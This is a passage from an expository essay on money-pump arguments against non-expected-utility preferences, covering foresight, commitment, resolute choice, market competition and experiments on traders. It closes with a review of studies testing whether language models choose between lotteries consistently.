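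The argument also applies to the two-stage example, although that example involves a tie. If the game ends at the first stage, both plans pay nothing, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. The initial $1 charge breaks the tie, because the agent would rather receive nothing than receive nothing and pay $1.

Elga and Gustafsson also show how to exploit agents without foresight, by starting them with a sum slightly better than Y. The agent pays to swap it for X, learns about the event and then swaps X for Y. In the two-ticket example, this is the pump that an agent with foresight avoids. Any agent that expects a reversal of this kind is therefore exploitable, whether it is sophisticated, is naive or judges each trade alone, unless it can ignore its later preferences.

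### A sophisticated agent that holds only money

If an agent has quasi-convex preferences and starts with a sure sum, it can never suffer a sure loss through trades it judges one at a time (Green's Theorem 3). This protects agents with convex probability weighting, but Elga and Gustafsson's argument implies that they lose the protection once they have foresight.

The agent with the 1992 medians illustrates this at high probabilities, where its weighting curve is convex. It values a coin toss between a sure $2,270 and an 80% chance of $4,000 at only about $2,144. Suppose it is about to receive $2,200 and knows that someone will toss a coin, announce the result, and offer to exchange the $2,200 for $2,270 on heads or for the 80% chance of $4,000 on tails. The agent will prefer either of these to $2,200 after the toss, but beforehand it prefers $2,200 to the coin toss. It will therefore give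 up as much as about $56 of its $2,200 to stop the offer from being made.

The offer would give the agent either $70 more for certain or a gamble worth $3,200 on average. The exploiter would lose money by carrying out this threat, so the agent might doubt that the offer will come. But if the agent has good reason to expect the offer, it will pay. In these schemes, then, agents that start with a sure sum lose money where they like mixtures if they lack foresight, and where they dislike mixtures if they have it.

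### Does the loss prove the agent irrational?

Rabinowicz thinks that agents with foresight can still lose money to a pump, but he doubts that this shows that their preferences are irrational. He compares them to someone who expects to be brainwashed into doubting a claim that the evidence supports. This person is right not to let the future doubts affect their present judgment. Yet a persistent bookmaker can guarantee that they lose money by selling them bets now and buying the bets back after the brainwashing. The person foresees the buyback but cannot prevent it, so they have no reason to refuse the earlier bets.

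Rabinowicz also describes a married couple with a shared bank account. The wife would swap x for y or z for x, and her husband would swap y for z. A seller can charge each of them in turn for these swaps until the couple has its original goods and less money. Neither spouse is irrational, although together they waste money. Rabinowicz suggests that one person at different times may be in a similar position. Being able to control one's later choices is useful, but he does not think reason demands it.

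For agents with prospect-theory preferences, the comparison with brainwashing is weak, because nothing damages the agent's judgment between the start of the game and its second stage, and the agent applies the same weighting function at both. The comparison with the couple is closer, since husband and wife share their money and neither can bind the other. But they disagree because they are different people, whereas the agent's two selves disagree only because their common weighting function violates independence. That supports Gustafsson's view that the preferences are at fault, though it doesn't settle whether preferences that lose the agent money must also be irrational.

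### What foresight costs without a seller

Foresight also affects how the agent behaves when nobody is trying to exploit it. *General Stopping Behaviors of Naive and Non-Committed Sophisticated Agents* (2017) describes a sophisticated gambler as one who looks for a stopping rule that none of his future selves will want to break. Such rules make him more cautious. *When to Quit Gambling, if You Must!* (2021) proves that in a casino model with a fixed number of bets, he stops no later than a naive gambler, whatever the parameters. Stopping earlier saves him money in an unfair casino.

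Ebert and Strack's *Never, Ever Getting Started* shows that, under the versions of prospect theory that fit the evidence, an agent that foresees its reversals but cannot commit itself never gambles or invests in the stock market, however high the expected gain. The naive agent in their other paper never stops gambling.

One example partly shows why foresight can keep the agent from gambling. Suppose the agent can make small fair bets and plans to stop when it has lost $3 or won $97. This gives it a 3% chance of winning $97, and the plan scores slightly above zero at the 1992 medians, so it would like to start. If it reached $90, however, continuing would give it a 93% chance of $97 and a 7% chance of ending $3 down, which scores 41.6, while leaving with $90 scores 52.4, so it would leave. The agent knows this at the start, so its real upper limit is at most $90. But with a limit of $90 it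 would leave at $85, and the limit falls again. Once the limit is below about $76, the prize is smaller and more likely, so the agent doesn't overweight its chance of winning enough to want to start.

The result holds only if the agent can keep betting in small steps. Barberis's sophisticated gambler, who faces at most five bets, still enters the casino in some cases. Where the result applies, the agent turns down favourable investments as well as unfair bets, which seems to cost it far more than a seller's $50 fee.

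Real agents may fall between the two extremes. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) models an agent that acquires foresight in rounds. In each round, the agent looks at how it would actually behave under its current strategy and adjusts. After several rounds, its strategy matches the sophisticated agent's. This takes longer for agents with stronger probability weighting, which are also the easiest to exploit.

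Some people seem to anticipate their own reversals. In experiments by Heimer and colleagues, more people accepted a risk when they could commit to their initial strategy. A naive agent would have no use for that option, since it already expects to follow its plan.

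## Does sticking to the original plan protect the agent?

An agent with foresight pays to have an offer withdrawn because it expects to accept the offer. If it could trust itself to decline, it would have no reason to pay. A committed agent can trust itself because it ranks its plans once, at the start, and then carries out the best one. This prevents every sure loss the agent can foresee, but it doesn't stop the agent from buying overpriced long shots.

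### Why a committed agent suffers no sure loss

A plan specifies what the agent will do at every point where it may have a choice, including how it will answer each offer. Each plan therefore leads to a single lottery over final payoffs, and the agent picks the plan whose lottery has the highest score V.

One available plan, R, is to refuse every offer. Suppose the agent picks a different plan, P, and suffers a sure loss. Then P leaves the agent with less than R would have, whatever happens. R therefore gives at least as good a chance as P of reaching any sum, and a better chance of reaching some, so R's lottery dominates P's. If the agent's preferences respect dominance, V(R) is greater than V(P), and the agent would not have picked P.

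The proof requires only that preferences respect dominance and that the agent evaluate all the plans from a single reference point, without assuming independence. Prospect theory meets the first condition. The second protects the agent from an exploiter who buys and sells the same $100 ticket under two descriptions, because an agent that ranks whole plans from one reference point sees that a round of these trades leaves it $20 poorer in every case.

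In the two-stage example, the agent starts with the $3,000 plan. The seller offers the $4,000 plan for a fee of $50, and will later offer $2,300 for the gamble. The agent then has three plans to compare:

| Plan | Possible results | Score at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to trade | 25%: $3,000; 75%: $0 | 333.7 |
| Pay $50 and keep the gamble | 20%: $3,950; 80%: −$50 | 334.2 |
| Pay $50, then sell the gamble for $2,300 | 25%: $2,250; 75%: −$50 | 215.0 |

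The committed agent pays the $50 and later turns down the $2,300. If it wins the gamble, it ends up $950 better off than if it had refused to trade. The seller, who was counting on getting the gamble back, only breaks even on average.

A committed agent can still do badly on average. In the two-ticket example, it gives up $185 for the coin toss and then refuses to sell its ticket for $148. The coin toss pays about $70 on average, so the agent loses about $115 on average. That is about three times the $37 that an agent judging each trade separately is certain to lose. The committed agent will also pay $1,000 for a one-in-a-million chance of $36 million, because that purchase involves no change of mind. Commitment does limit repeat purchases, since an agent that is barely willing to buy one such ticket and plans to stop there will not buy another after the first loses.

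### Binding devices

The proof assumes that the agent can carry out its plan, which is the hard part. In the two-stage example, the agent must turn down $3,000 for a gamble that it now values at $2,270, so it needs something to hold it to its plan.

One solution is for the agent to make its plan harder to abandon. Barberis's gambler can leave his bank card at home. The agent in the two-stage example could sign a contract that makes it pay a penalty if it accepts the $3,000. It values the gamble at about $2,270, so the penalty would have to be more than about $730 to make it turn down the money.

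Such a contract can fail if the person who enforces it is willing to renegotiate. Suppose the agent promises a friend $1,000 if it takes the $3,000. The friend gets nothing if the agent sticks to its plan, so at the second stage the friend can offer to cancel the contract for $700. The agent accepts because it prefers the remaining $2,300 to the gamble, and it loses money to the friend instead of the seller.

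A device may also cost money. The agent would pay up to about $50 for one, just as it would pay to have the later offer withdrawn. If it paid that much, it would end up about $50 poorer than an agent that keeps to the same plan without one. Often no device is for sale, and a seller who wants to run a money pump has no reason to supply one.

### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen argued in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) that an agent can stick to a plan without commitment devices. A resolute agent follows its plan because it adopted that plan, even if it would choose differently had it reached the same point without one.

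McClennen's case for resolute choice is pragmatic. When someone charges $50 to withhold the $3,000 offer, a sophisticated agent pays and keeps the gamble, $50 poorer, while a resolute agent refuses to pay, declines the $3,000 and keeps the whole gamble. The agent prefers the resolute result at the start, and would still prefer it at the second stage if those were the only two options. McClennen treats the agent at different times somewhat like partners who both gain by cooperating.

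At the second stage, however, the agent can also take the $3,000, which it prefers to both other options. To cooperate, the later self must therefore give up something it wants for the sake of an arrangement that has already served its purpose.

### Counting risks already borne

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, proposed a rule that makes this sacrifice unnecessary. The agent keeps counting the 75% risk it has survived, so it values an option X by the lottery it would have been part of from the start:

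> value of X at the second stage = V(25% chance of X, 75% chance of nothing)

The sure $3,000 then scores 334 and the gamble scores 386, as they did before the game began, so the agent keeps the gamble without acting against its preferences.

Elga and Gustafsson defend the opposite assumption, that possibilities an agent has ruled out should not affect how it compares its remaining options. They imagine a lottery that draws one number from 1 to 500. Someone holding two tickets learns that the number is either 5 or 18. To compare the tickets, it seems enough to look at what each pays on those two numbers. The assumption does not presuppose independence, and several theories that violate independence satisfy it. Machina's rule violates it, because the rule lets the agent's choice depend on what the tickets would have paid on the other 498 numbers.

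### An offer the agent did not foresee

Machina's rule has an advantage over resolute choice when an offer comes as a surprise. Suppose the agent has paid for the $4,000 plan, reaches the second stage and only then is offered $2,300 for the gamble. Its plan doesn't cover this offer. If the agent treats the offer as a new problem, it accepts. In that case, a seller can exploit a resolute agent by not announcing the second trade in advance.

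Under Machina's rule, the agent needs no plan for the offer. If we leave aside the $50 it has paid, it compares a 25% chance of the sum on offer with a 20% chance of $4,000, so it sells the gamble only for about $3,535 or more. If it ignored the past, it would accept $2,270. But $3,535 is also more than the gamble's average payoff of $3,200, so a different seller could profit by selling the agent the gamble. An agent that reached the second stage with a sure $3,500 would exchange it for the gamble and lose $300 on average.

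A surprise offer can still harm the agent if it could come on more than one branch. In the earlier coin toss, the agent gets a sure $2,270 on heads and an 80% chance of $4,000 on tails. Before the toss, this gamble is worth about $2,144 to the agent. After the toss, a stranger offers to swap whichever prize the agent has for the other one, for a fee of $100.

If the coin landed heads, the agent assumes that tails would have given it the 80% chance of $4,000. Swapping would give it that chance on both sides of the coin, with $100 less on heads. It values this at about $2,185, so it accepts. If the coin landed tails, swapping would give it $2,270 on heads and $2,170 on tails. It values this at about $2,212, so it also accepts. Since it accepts either way, it ends up with the original coin toss with the sides reversed and $100 less on each side. The original lottery dominates this one, although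 the loss is not certain, because the agent may swap $2,270 for a gamble that wins. If it had known about both swaps, it would have accepted only one of them.

Under Machina's rule, the agent must also decide how far back to look. In the two-stage game, its choice depends on whether it counts an earlier risk of at least 11% of getting nothing. Suppose one player survives the first stage and a second player receives an identical place in the game as a gift after that stage. They have the same wealth, preferences and options. Under Machina's rule, the first player should gamble, and the second should take the money if its history starts with the gift. But the second player may also have run risks on the way to receiving the gift, and most people who look back far enough can find an 11% chance that they would never have had the choice.

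A resolute agent seems to have a natural starting point, the moment when it made its plan. But it could also make a new plan at the second stage, and the best plan from there is to take the $3,000. To avoid switching, the agent needs a reason to follow the older plan instead of the newer one.

### Gustafsson's case against resolute choice

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson argues that resolute choice stops looking plausible once someone explains how it works. He finds six explanations in the literature and rejects them all as replies to money-pump arguments. He develops his objections for agents with circular preferences, but most of them also apply to an agent that planned to gamble and can now take $3,000.

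The agent may stick to the plan by choosing against its preference, declining the $3,000 even though it would rather take it. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because an agent's preferences should already reflect everything it cares about. The philosopher David Gauthier defended such choices, arguing that following the plan gives the agent a better prospect than it would have had without a plan. Gustafsson replies that this comparison no longer matters at the second stage, when the alternative to gambling is a sure $3,000, which the agent prefers.

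The philosopher Johanna Thoma gives the best answer by questioning the standard that the objection uses. *Advice for the Steady* (Thoma 2017) argues that arguments from sure loss rely on two different ideas of what it means to serve one's ends. If an agent's ends are its current preferences over lotteries, it should act on them, but these arguments fail to show that losing money along the way is a mistake. If its ends are more basic desires, such as the desire for money, a sure loss is clearly bad, but there is no general reason why the agent must always act on its current preferences over lotteries. It could avoid the loss by ignoring them at the crucial moment.

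*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) applies this to independence. It argues that if attitudes to lotteries matter in their own right, nobody can show that the agent's choices over time were irrational. If they don't, the agent can avoid the bad choices while keeping preferences that violate independence.

Gustafsson discusses a related argument by Thoma (2020) that involves two standards. Under the first, the agent should choose the prospect it most prefers among those still open to it, which at the second stage means taking the $3,000. Under the second, it should do well by its preferences over the prospects open to it at the start, which means gambling. Gustafsson sees no reason to choose between the standards, since they never conflict for an expected-utility maximiser. He says that if an agent's preferences force it to violate one of them, the agent is irrational.

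That conclusion follows only if the same agent must meet both standards. A resolute agent that accepts only the standard based on its initial prospects can always meet it, and never suffers a foreseeable sure loss. Gustafsson would need a separate argument that the agent must also accept the other standard, because the money pump does not show this.

In one version of sticking to the plan, which Gustafsson attributes to McClennen, an agent that adopts the plan to gamble comes to prefer gambling at the second stage. Gustafsson regards this as a victory for money-pump arguments, because an agent that must change its preferences to avoid exploitation had the wrong preferences to begin with. He adds that the original problem did not include the option of revising one's preferences. If a problem does include it, a seller can attach a high enough cost to it that the agent rejects it.

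McClennen could reply that the change is small. The agent still weights probabilities as before and changes its ranking only inside the plan. Without a plan, it still prefers $3,000 to the gamble. Thoma makes a similar point about circular preferences, which an agent could adjust temporarily and otherwise keep. Losing money in a pump therefore gives the agent a reason to make an exception, but not to start maximising expected utility. The objection about costs is stronger, because Gustafsson needs only one possible situation in which the preferences lead to exploitation, and an agent that finds it costly to resolve would be exploitable in some situations. The objection has less force against an agent that can resolve at no cost.

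**Losing the ability to deviate.** On this view, adopting the plan makes it impossible to take the $3,000 later. Gustafsson objects that people who have made a plan can still depart from it, even if they never do. And if adopting a plan did remove later options, adopting it would be another option missing from the original problem, like Odysseus's ropes.

This is hard to defend as an account of willpower. The best reply is that it correctly describes binding devices, and some agents, such as a machine that can only carry out a stored plan, may have one built in.

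**Preferring to be steadfast.** The agent may still prefer the $3,000 but also have a second-order preference for keeping to its plans, that is, a preference about which of its preferences to act on. Gustafsson replies that if the agent cares about keeping to its plans, its overall preferences should already reflect this, and expected utility theory is about overall preferences. A separate second-order preference is then unnecessary.

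Wanting to be a certain kind of chooser is different from wanting a certain result, so someone could appeal to it to defend sticking to the plan. Such a desire is central to Thoma's own theory, but there it counts against sticking to the plan. She holds that agents must satisfy expected utility theory if they want their choice dispositions to be stable over time and across contexts. A resolute agent lacks that stability, since it takes the $3,000 when it has no plan and refuses it when it has one. An agent that wants to be steadfast about its plans would therefore have to care less about choosing the same way in the same situation.

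The agent might count its history as part of the outcome, and so like $3,000 gained by abandoning a plan less than $3,000 gained by following one. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about this difference for its own sake. Having once adopted a plan does not in itself give the agent a reason to follow it now, and its reasons for adopting the plan have lapsed. He also rejects a basic preference for not being money-pumped, because he thinks a lost chance to keep something for free is a sunk cost.

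Machina has an example in which history clearly matters. A mother has two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and one treat that she cannot divide. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either. Abigail wins the toss. If the mother now ignored the result, she would want to toss again. Instead she gives Abigail the treat, which seems perfectly reasonable.

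Gustafsson answers that the mother cares about fairness, so Abigail getting the treat fairly and Abigail getting it unfairly are different outcomes. Her choice then depends only on the outcomes still open to her. But this reply allows outcomes to include some history, so he needs a rule for which history counts. He treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. He acknowledges that this departs from a purely formal decision theory, which places no limits on what an agent may care about.

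A defender of prospect theory could say that losing a gamble after turning down $3,000 feels worse than going out in the first stage, and that this is as legitimate a concern as fairness. But if any feature of the past can count as part of an outcome, an agent can describe almost any series of choices as consistent with the axioms. The defence also does little for the agent in the two-stage example, who needs a reason to gamble, because the fear of regret is a reason to take the $3,000.

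**Keeping to the plan unless one prefers not to.** This is the mildest version. Gustafsson objects that rationality does not require it, since he sees nothing irrational in an agent departing from a plan it has no preference for following. The reply is that a habit can be sensible without being required, and Rabinowicz thinks an agent can reasonably expect itself to act this way. The habit protects agents that cannot compare some of their options. An agent with prospect-theory preferences can compare them all, so the habit affects only ties and hardly helps. For example, an agent that values its ticket at exactly $148 would keep it when offered $148, so the seller would have to offer a few cents more.

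### Safe behaviour without consistent preferences

Gustafsson's objections concern whether resolute behaviour is rational. In *On money pumps* (2001), the economists Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden instead ask which patterns of behaviour are safe. They formally define invulnerability to money pumps and add a requirement they call maximal opportunism, which is roughly that an agent should not pass up gains it could have for nothing. Without such a requirement, an agent could be safe by refusing every trade. They show that behaviour can meet both conditions while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions.

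A simple rule shows how this is possible. Given any series of offers, the agent lists its available plans and crosses out each one that another plan dominates. It then picks any of the rest, perhaps the first in alphabetical order, and carries it out. The job candidate who starts with contract A can keep A, pay $20 for C, pay $40 in total for B, or pay $60 in total to get A back. Keeping A dominates the last plan, so the candidate crosses that one out. The candidate may choose any of the others, and may make a different choice if the same offers come up again.

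This agent may choose A over B, B over C and C over A when it faces them in pairs. It may violate independence, and it need not have preferences at all. But it never follows a dominated plan, one that would leave it with less than some other plan no matter what happens, so it never takes a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The proof for committed agents used preferences only to exclude dominated plans, and the rule excludes them directly.

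Cubitt and Sugden then identify two further conditions that, together with maximal opportunism, do lead back to the standard theory. An agent that meets all three chooses as if it had a consistent ranking of its options and satisfies the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, a close relative of independence, a result that two options share when some event occurs should not affect the choice between them. Avoiding money pumps is therefore not enough to establish the standard axioms without some additional assumption about how an agent's choices fit together. Gustafsson assumes, for example, that only what the agent can still reach should matter to its choice, which resolute agents deny.

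The crossing-out rule requires the agent to know all the offers in advance. If it treats each of the dean's offers as a separate problem, it can pay for all three. An agent that cannot foresee the offers can instead remember what it started with and refuse any trade that would make it certain to end with less. The candidate then rejects the dean's third swap, because it would end up with contract A and $60 less than it started with. In the two-stage example, the agent that has paid $50 refuses to sell the gamble for $2,300, because it could have had $3,000.

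## How often does this happen to people, and does it happen to AI models?

An agent that remembers what it started with can refuse the trade that would complete a pump, so a seller needs a customer who judges each offer without considering earlier trades. The seller must also know the customer's preferences and see the outcomes of uncertain events as they happen. Casinos, brokers and online game companies meet these conditions to some degree, because they record what each customer does and decide when to make an offer. But the pumps described so far also assume that no other seller makes the customer a better offer, which would be untrue in many markets.

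### What competition does to a pump

In the two-stage example, the seller charges $50 for the first swap and later buys the gamble back for $2,300. The gamble pays $3,200 on average, so a rival could offer more than $2,300 and still expect a profit. If enough buyers compete and care only about average profit, they bid the price up to about $3,200. The first fee stays at $50, because the $4,000 plan pays $50 more on average than the $3,000 plan.

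| | Game ends at the first stage (75%) | Game reaches the second stage (25%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent refuses all trades | $0 | $3,000 | $750 |
| Agent trades with a single seller | −$50 | $2,250 | $525 |
| Agent trades with competing sellers | −$50 | $3,150 | $750 |

With competing sellers, the agent has in effect paid $50 for a 25% chance of gaining $200, which is a fair bet. It still changes its mind, but nobody profits from this.

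The same reasoning applies to any pump. If competition makes every trade fair, so that the agent gives up as much value on average as it receives, no series of trades can change its average wealth. A sure loss would lower that average, so it cannot happen. This holds for any preferences, including those with probability weighting, but only if the sellers know the odds, have no costs and don't mind risk, and the agent hears every offer and takes the best one.

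Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove a related result for people who change their minds about when to consume. In a market where prices adjust until supply equals demand, no such consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what she started with, whatever she believes about her own later behaviour. The proof assumes time-separable preferences, meaning the value of a plan is the sum of separate values for each period.

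*Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) gives an example of an agent that consumes over three days. Each day, the agent counts that day in full and every later day at half. On day 1, it therefore wants equal amounts on days 2 and 3. When day 2 arrives, it wants twice as much on day 2 as on day 3, because day 2 now counts in full. The agent is naive, so it does not expect this change.

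| Amounts on days 1, 2 and 3 | Single seller | Competing sellers |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the trade on day 1 | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the trade on day 2 | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

The single seller makes offers the agent finds just good enough to accept, and the agent ends up with less on every day. Competing sellers exchange one unit for one unit, so the trade on day 2 undoes the trade on day 1.

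### Where competition fails to protect

Laibson imagines someone who believes eating an apple will save their life and would pay $10 million for one. In a competitive market, this mistake costs them nothing, because they pay the same price as everyone else. But if they believe only one farm's apples will work, that farm can charge them $10 million. A company that sells items for its own video game has similar power over prices, because no rival can sell the same items.

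In the 2004 version of *Safety in Markets*, Yariv and Laibson found that trading costs make guaranteed losses plausible, but only for agents who misjudge their own later behaviour. If each trade in the three-day example carried a small fee, the naive agent would pay it twice and end with the amounts it started with, less the fees. Nobody would necessarily profit, because the fees may only cover the cost of trading.

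Competition also does not prevent losses that are almost certain. At fair odds, a $1,000 ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning would pay $1 billion, and an agent with the 1992 median parameters would readily buy it. Its expected wealth would not change, but it would lose the $1,000 in all but one case in a million. Laibson and Yariv's result applies to a market in equilibrium, but Azevedo and Gottlieb showed that competing sellers never reach equilibrium with these agents.

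Even agents with foresight can end up with something they like less than what they started with. Laibson considers a sophisticated agent that starts with 2.5 units on day 1, 2 on day 2 and 1.5 on day 3. It knows that on day 2 it will trade away part of what it has left for day 3, so it consumes more on day 1 and ends with 3, 2 and 1. On each of the three days, the agent would rank the original amounts higher, but this is not a sure loss because it has more on day 1.

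Customers may also fail to notice part of the price. Laibson describes a model he developed with the economist Xavier Gabaix, in which some bank customers do not foresee the fees they will run up. Suppose an account costs a bank $100 to provide, and half of its customers will pay $60 each in unexpected fees. Competition pushes the opening price down to $70, which returns the fees to customers as a group and leaves the bank no profit. The careless customers pay $130 and subsidize the careful ones, who pay $70 and take some trouble to avoid the fees. A rival that advertised a $100 account with no hidden fees would not attract the careful customers if avoiding the fees was less than $30 worth of trouble. Careless customers who learned about the fees from its advertising could also stay with their bank and avoid them.

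Sellers can also work out whom to target. Laibson cites a study by Ru and Schoar (2018) of credit card offers sent by post. Card issuers sent less educated people offers with lower introductory rates but much higher fees for paying late or exceeding the credit limit. The issuers only needed to know that some groups were more likely to incur the fees, not anyone's exact preferences. A platform that records every purchase its users make can learn far more about them.

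### Buyers who copy other buyers

*Money Pumps in the Market* (Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2008) studies buyers who make a different mistake. Each buyer observes one person who has already bought a lottery, and buys it if that person's experience was good.

A seller can exploit a buyer who judges a lottery from a single draw by offering one that usually wins a little and occasionally loses a lot. Suppose the lottery has a 90% chance of winning $1 and a 10% chance of losing $50. Nine out of ten such buyers will see a win and buy, although the lottery loses $4.10 on average. An agent with the median prospect-theory parameters from 1992 would refuse if it knew the odds.

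*Money pumps in the market* (2006), a working paper by Rubinstein and Spiegler, shows that the same exploitation can happen through a market, as speculative trade in an asset that has no value of its own. The market limits this exploitation in their model, whereas it removes it in Laibson and Yariv's. Laibson and Yariv's consumers know what they are buying and may be wrong only about their own later choices, while Rubinstein and Spiegler's buyers are wrong about the lottery itself.

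### Do people depart from their plans?

A seller can run this money pump only on customers who reverse their plans. Heimer and colleagues studied brokerage records of 187,521 traders and about 15.6 million positions between 2013 and 2015, most of them bets on exchange rates with borrowed money. The brokerage required traders to set a loss limit and a gain limit when they opened a position. It closed the position automatically if the loss or gain reached its limit, but until then the trader could move the limits or close the position by hand. The records therefore contain both each trader's plan and what the trader then did.

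Of the traders, 46% most often planned to set their gain limit further away than their loss limit, and 32% most often planned the opposite. The rest usually kept the default of equal limits. When a position was losing money, traders most often responded by moving the loss limit further away. When it was making money, they most often closed it by hand before it reached the gain limit. After adjusting for borrowing, the median position opened with a gain limit 3.94 percentage points wider than its loss limit. By the time it closed, the loss limit was 5.46 points wider than the gain limit.

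These traders may have had good reasons to change their plans, such as news about a currency. Heimer and colleagues therefore also ran experiments in which the odds never changed. A 2021 draft of their paper reported two preregistered experiments with 940 participants, and by 2023 the series had 2,621 participants. In the main experiment, 295 people recruited online could bet 50 cents at even odds. One group could take a single bet. A second group received $13 and could take up to 26 bets, deciding after each one whether to continue. A third group had the same choice but first had to set binding gain and loss limits.

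Of the 99 people with binding limits, 94 accepted the first bet, and 84% of those set a smaller limit for losses than for gains. On average they planned to stop after losing $4.20 or winning $7.99. People who decided as they went along were instead more than 20 percentage points more likely to continue after losing the first bet than after winning it. The experimenters had given everyone the money they were betting, which can make people bolder. When Heimer and colleagues removed the impression of betting with someone else's money, fewer people bet in every group, but the differences between the groups remained.

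Barberis predicted this gap between plan and behaviour for gamblers with prospect-theory preferences. But the bets were fair and nobody tried to sell the participants anything, so changing their plans cost them nothing on average. The experiment shows that a seller could find suitable customers, but not how much money the seller could take from them.

An older experiment comes closer to the two-stage example. Heimer and colleagues report that Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) tested four principles that together would make people's choices in such games consistent. Only one failed, the principle that people choose the same way before an earlier risk as after it. But Heimer and colleagues point out that the participants chose before seeing how the earlier gamble turned out.

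### Partial awareness

People with binding limits were 13 percentage points more likely to accept the first bet than people who decided as they went along, which suggests that some people foresaw that they would not keep to their plans. Most people without binding limits bet anyway, and most of them probably expected to keep to their plans.

In another experiment, 149 people set limits before learning whether the limits would be binding. Among those with non-binding limits who reached one, 80.7% kept betting. Yet people with non-binding limits had been about as willing to start betting as people with binding ones. Heimer and colleagues call this an "illusion of commitment". They suspect that a European rule requiring brokers to tell clients when a portfolio has lost 10% of its value may have the same effect, by encouraging clients to take risks that they expect the warning to control.

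A firm could profit from either kind of customer. Those who foresee that they will reverse their plans might pay for a binding limit. In simulations with prospect-theory preferences, Heimer and colleagues found that such people would pay up to 166% of a single stake, or 83 cents on a 50-cent bet. The firm can also draw in customers who trust themselves too much by offering a nonbinding limit, which costs it nothing.

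People's choices also depend on how a firm asks the question. Heimer and colleagues told 160 people the result of their first bet and then asked how much they would be willing to win or lose in total, including that result. The options were the same as when people decided whether to bet again, but their answers now matched their original plans. They accepted larger total gains than losses, whether they had won or lost the first bet. This resembles the rule of refusing any trade that would leave one worse off than at the start, since both require people to look at the total, whereas a seller would naturally ask only about the next bet.

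Heimer and colleagues cite Imas (2016), who found that people take more risk after a loss that exists only on paper and less after one they have actually paid. He explains this by saying that people's reference points move once they pay the loss. If that is right, the two-ticket pump would often fail when people pay for the coin toss with their own money, but the two-stage pump would still work.

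Clear cases are hard to identify outside experiments, because an observer has to know that the customer got nothing else of value from the trades. Contributors to the forum thread *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* suggested casinos, loans against the next pay cheque and auctions that charge for every bid. Others replied that gamblers may be paying for entertainment and that borrowers are paying to have money two weeks earlier. One contributor described an acquaintance who kept buying game consoles, running short of rent money and selling them to friends at a loss. This looks like a repeated pump, although nobody seems to have planned it, and other contributors thought he was just bad at budgeting. The thread is a collection of guesses, so it cannot show how common money pumps are.

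### Language models

Researchers can ask a language model to choose between lotteries, just as Tversky and Kahneman asked students. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), the MIT economist Isaiah Andrews reviews such work and proposes more systematic tests, but doesn't run any himself. He reports that Tak and colleagues (2026) tested models against the axioms of expected utility, including independence, and found widespread violations. Models that reasoned more before answering came substantially closer to satisfying the axioms.

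By Green's second theorem, an agent whose preferences violate independence can be exploited from some starting position. But the theorem assumes stable preferences, and violating independence does not show that a model distorts probabilities as people do. Andrews warns that a model may answer the same problem differently when only the wording or word order changes. A seller could not plan a two-stage pump around such inconsistent answers, but it might instead profit by describing a ticket one way when buying it and another way when selling it back, as the exploiter did with the $100 coin toss.

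Chadwick and colleagues (2025) come closest to studying exploitation. According to Andrews, they observe that some models give inconsistent probabilities, which allow a Dutch book, and have circular preferences, which allow a money pump like the dean's. Andrews does not say whether they carried out the trades or only showed that the models' answers would permit them. Both faults are distinct from probability weighting, and an agent with prospect-theory preferences and a fixed reference point has neither.

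Other results are more favourable to the models, but they are weak evidence about these pumps. Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5, an early model, a series of budgets to divide between two goods at different prices, in tasks involving risk, time, food and sharing with others. They scored how closely the choices fit a single stable ranking, where 1 is a perfect fit. The model averaged more than 0.997 in every area and did better than people in similar experiments. An agent with the 1992 median parameters would score 1, because it ranks all its options by a single number, but it would still pay for both swaps in the two-stage example.

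Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found that larger models largely satisfy the expected-utility axioms. Andrews regards this as contested because Ajayi and colleagues (2026) later found substantial inconsistency when they tested similar preferences under more pressure. Wen (2025) found that models also became less consistent when told to play a specialist, such as a biotechnology expert. Andrews recommends giving a model one role for each set of questions, since there is no reason to expect its answers as a forecaster to agree with its answers as a shopper.

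### Checking a model's own answers

Andrews proposes three checks that don't require knowing the right answers. Each uses a theorem that gives exact conditions for a set of answers to be consistent, so if a model passes, no further test of the same answers can show them to be inconsistent by that standard. The table also shows how an agent with the 1992 median parameters would do.

| What the model does | When it passes | Agent with the 1992 medians |
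|---|---|---|
| Gives probabilities for related events | No set of bets at those probabilities would be certain to cost it money | Passes |
| Divides budgets between goods at different prices | One stable ranking could explain all its choices | Passes |
| Divides budgets between payouts that depend on which event occurs | One set of probabilities and one utility function, with no increasing taste for extra money, could explain all its choices | Can fail |

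The agent passes the check on probabilities because it reports the true ones and distorts them only when making choices. Asking it for prices instead would reveal the distortion, because it underprices the pair of coin tickets that together pay a guaranteed sum. Andrews measures inconsistency by the most a bettor can be sure of winning per dollar staked, which is about 8 cents for those tickets if the agent values money linearly.

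Only the check on payouts tests for expected utility, and the agent can fail it in six suitable questions. When two events are equally likely, the agent's weighting curve leads it to buy equal payouts for both, even if one payout costs 30% more than the other. An expected-utility maximizer would do this only if its utility function bent sharply at that payout. To do the same at several levels of wealth, it would need a function with several sharp bends. Extra money would then lose value so quickly that the maximizer would hardly ever buy unequal payouts. But when one payout costs 50% more than the other, the agent buys about twice as much of the cheaper one. Andrews writes that nobody appears to have run this kind of test on a language model.

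He also suggests using the scores in training to penalise inconsistent answers. Scores used this way should change gradually, he argues, so that training can reduce small inconsistencies as well as large ones. There is some evidence that this general kind of training can help. Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that models failed to update probabilities correctly but improved dramatically after training on the predictions of a model that updated them correctly.

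None of Andrews's checks involves a sequence of trades. To test whether the two-stage pump works on a model, a tester would have to offer the two swaps one at a time and run the first stage between them. The result might depend on whether the model can see its earlier trades. If each offer arrives in a new conversation, the model has to judge each one on its own, as Green's agent does. If the earlier trades remain in its prompt, it can consider what it started with and refuse the second swap.

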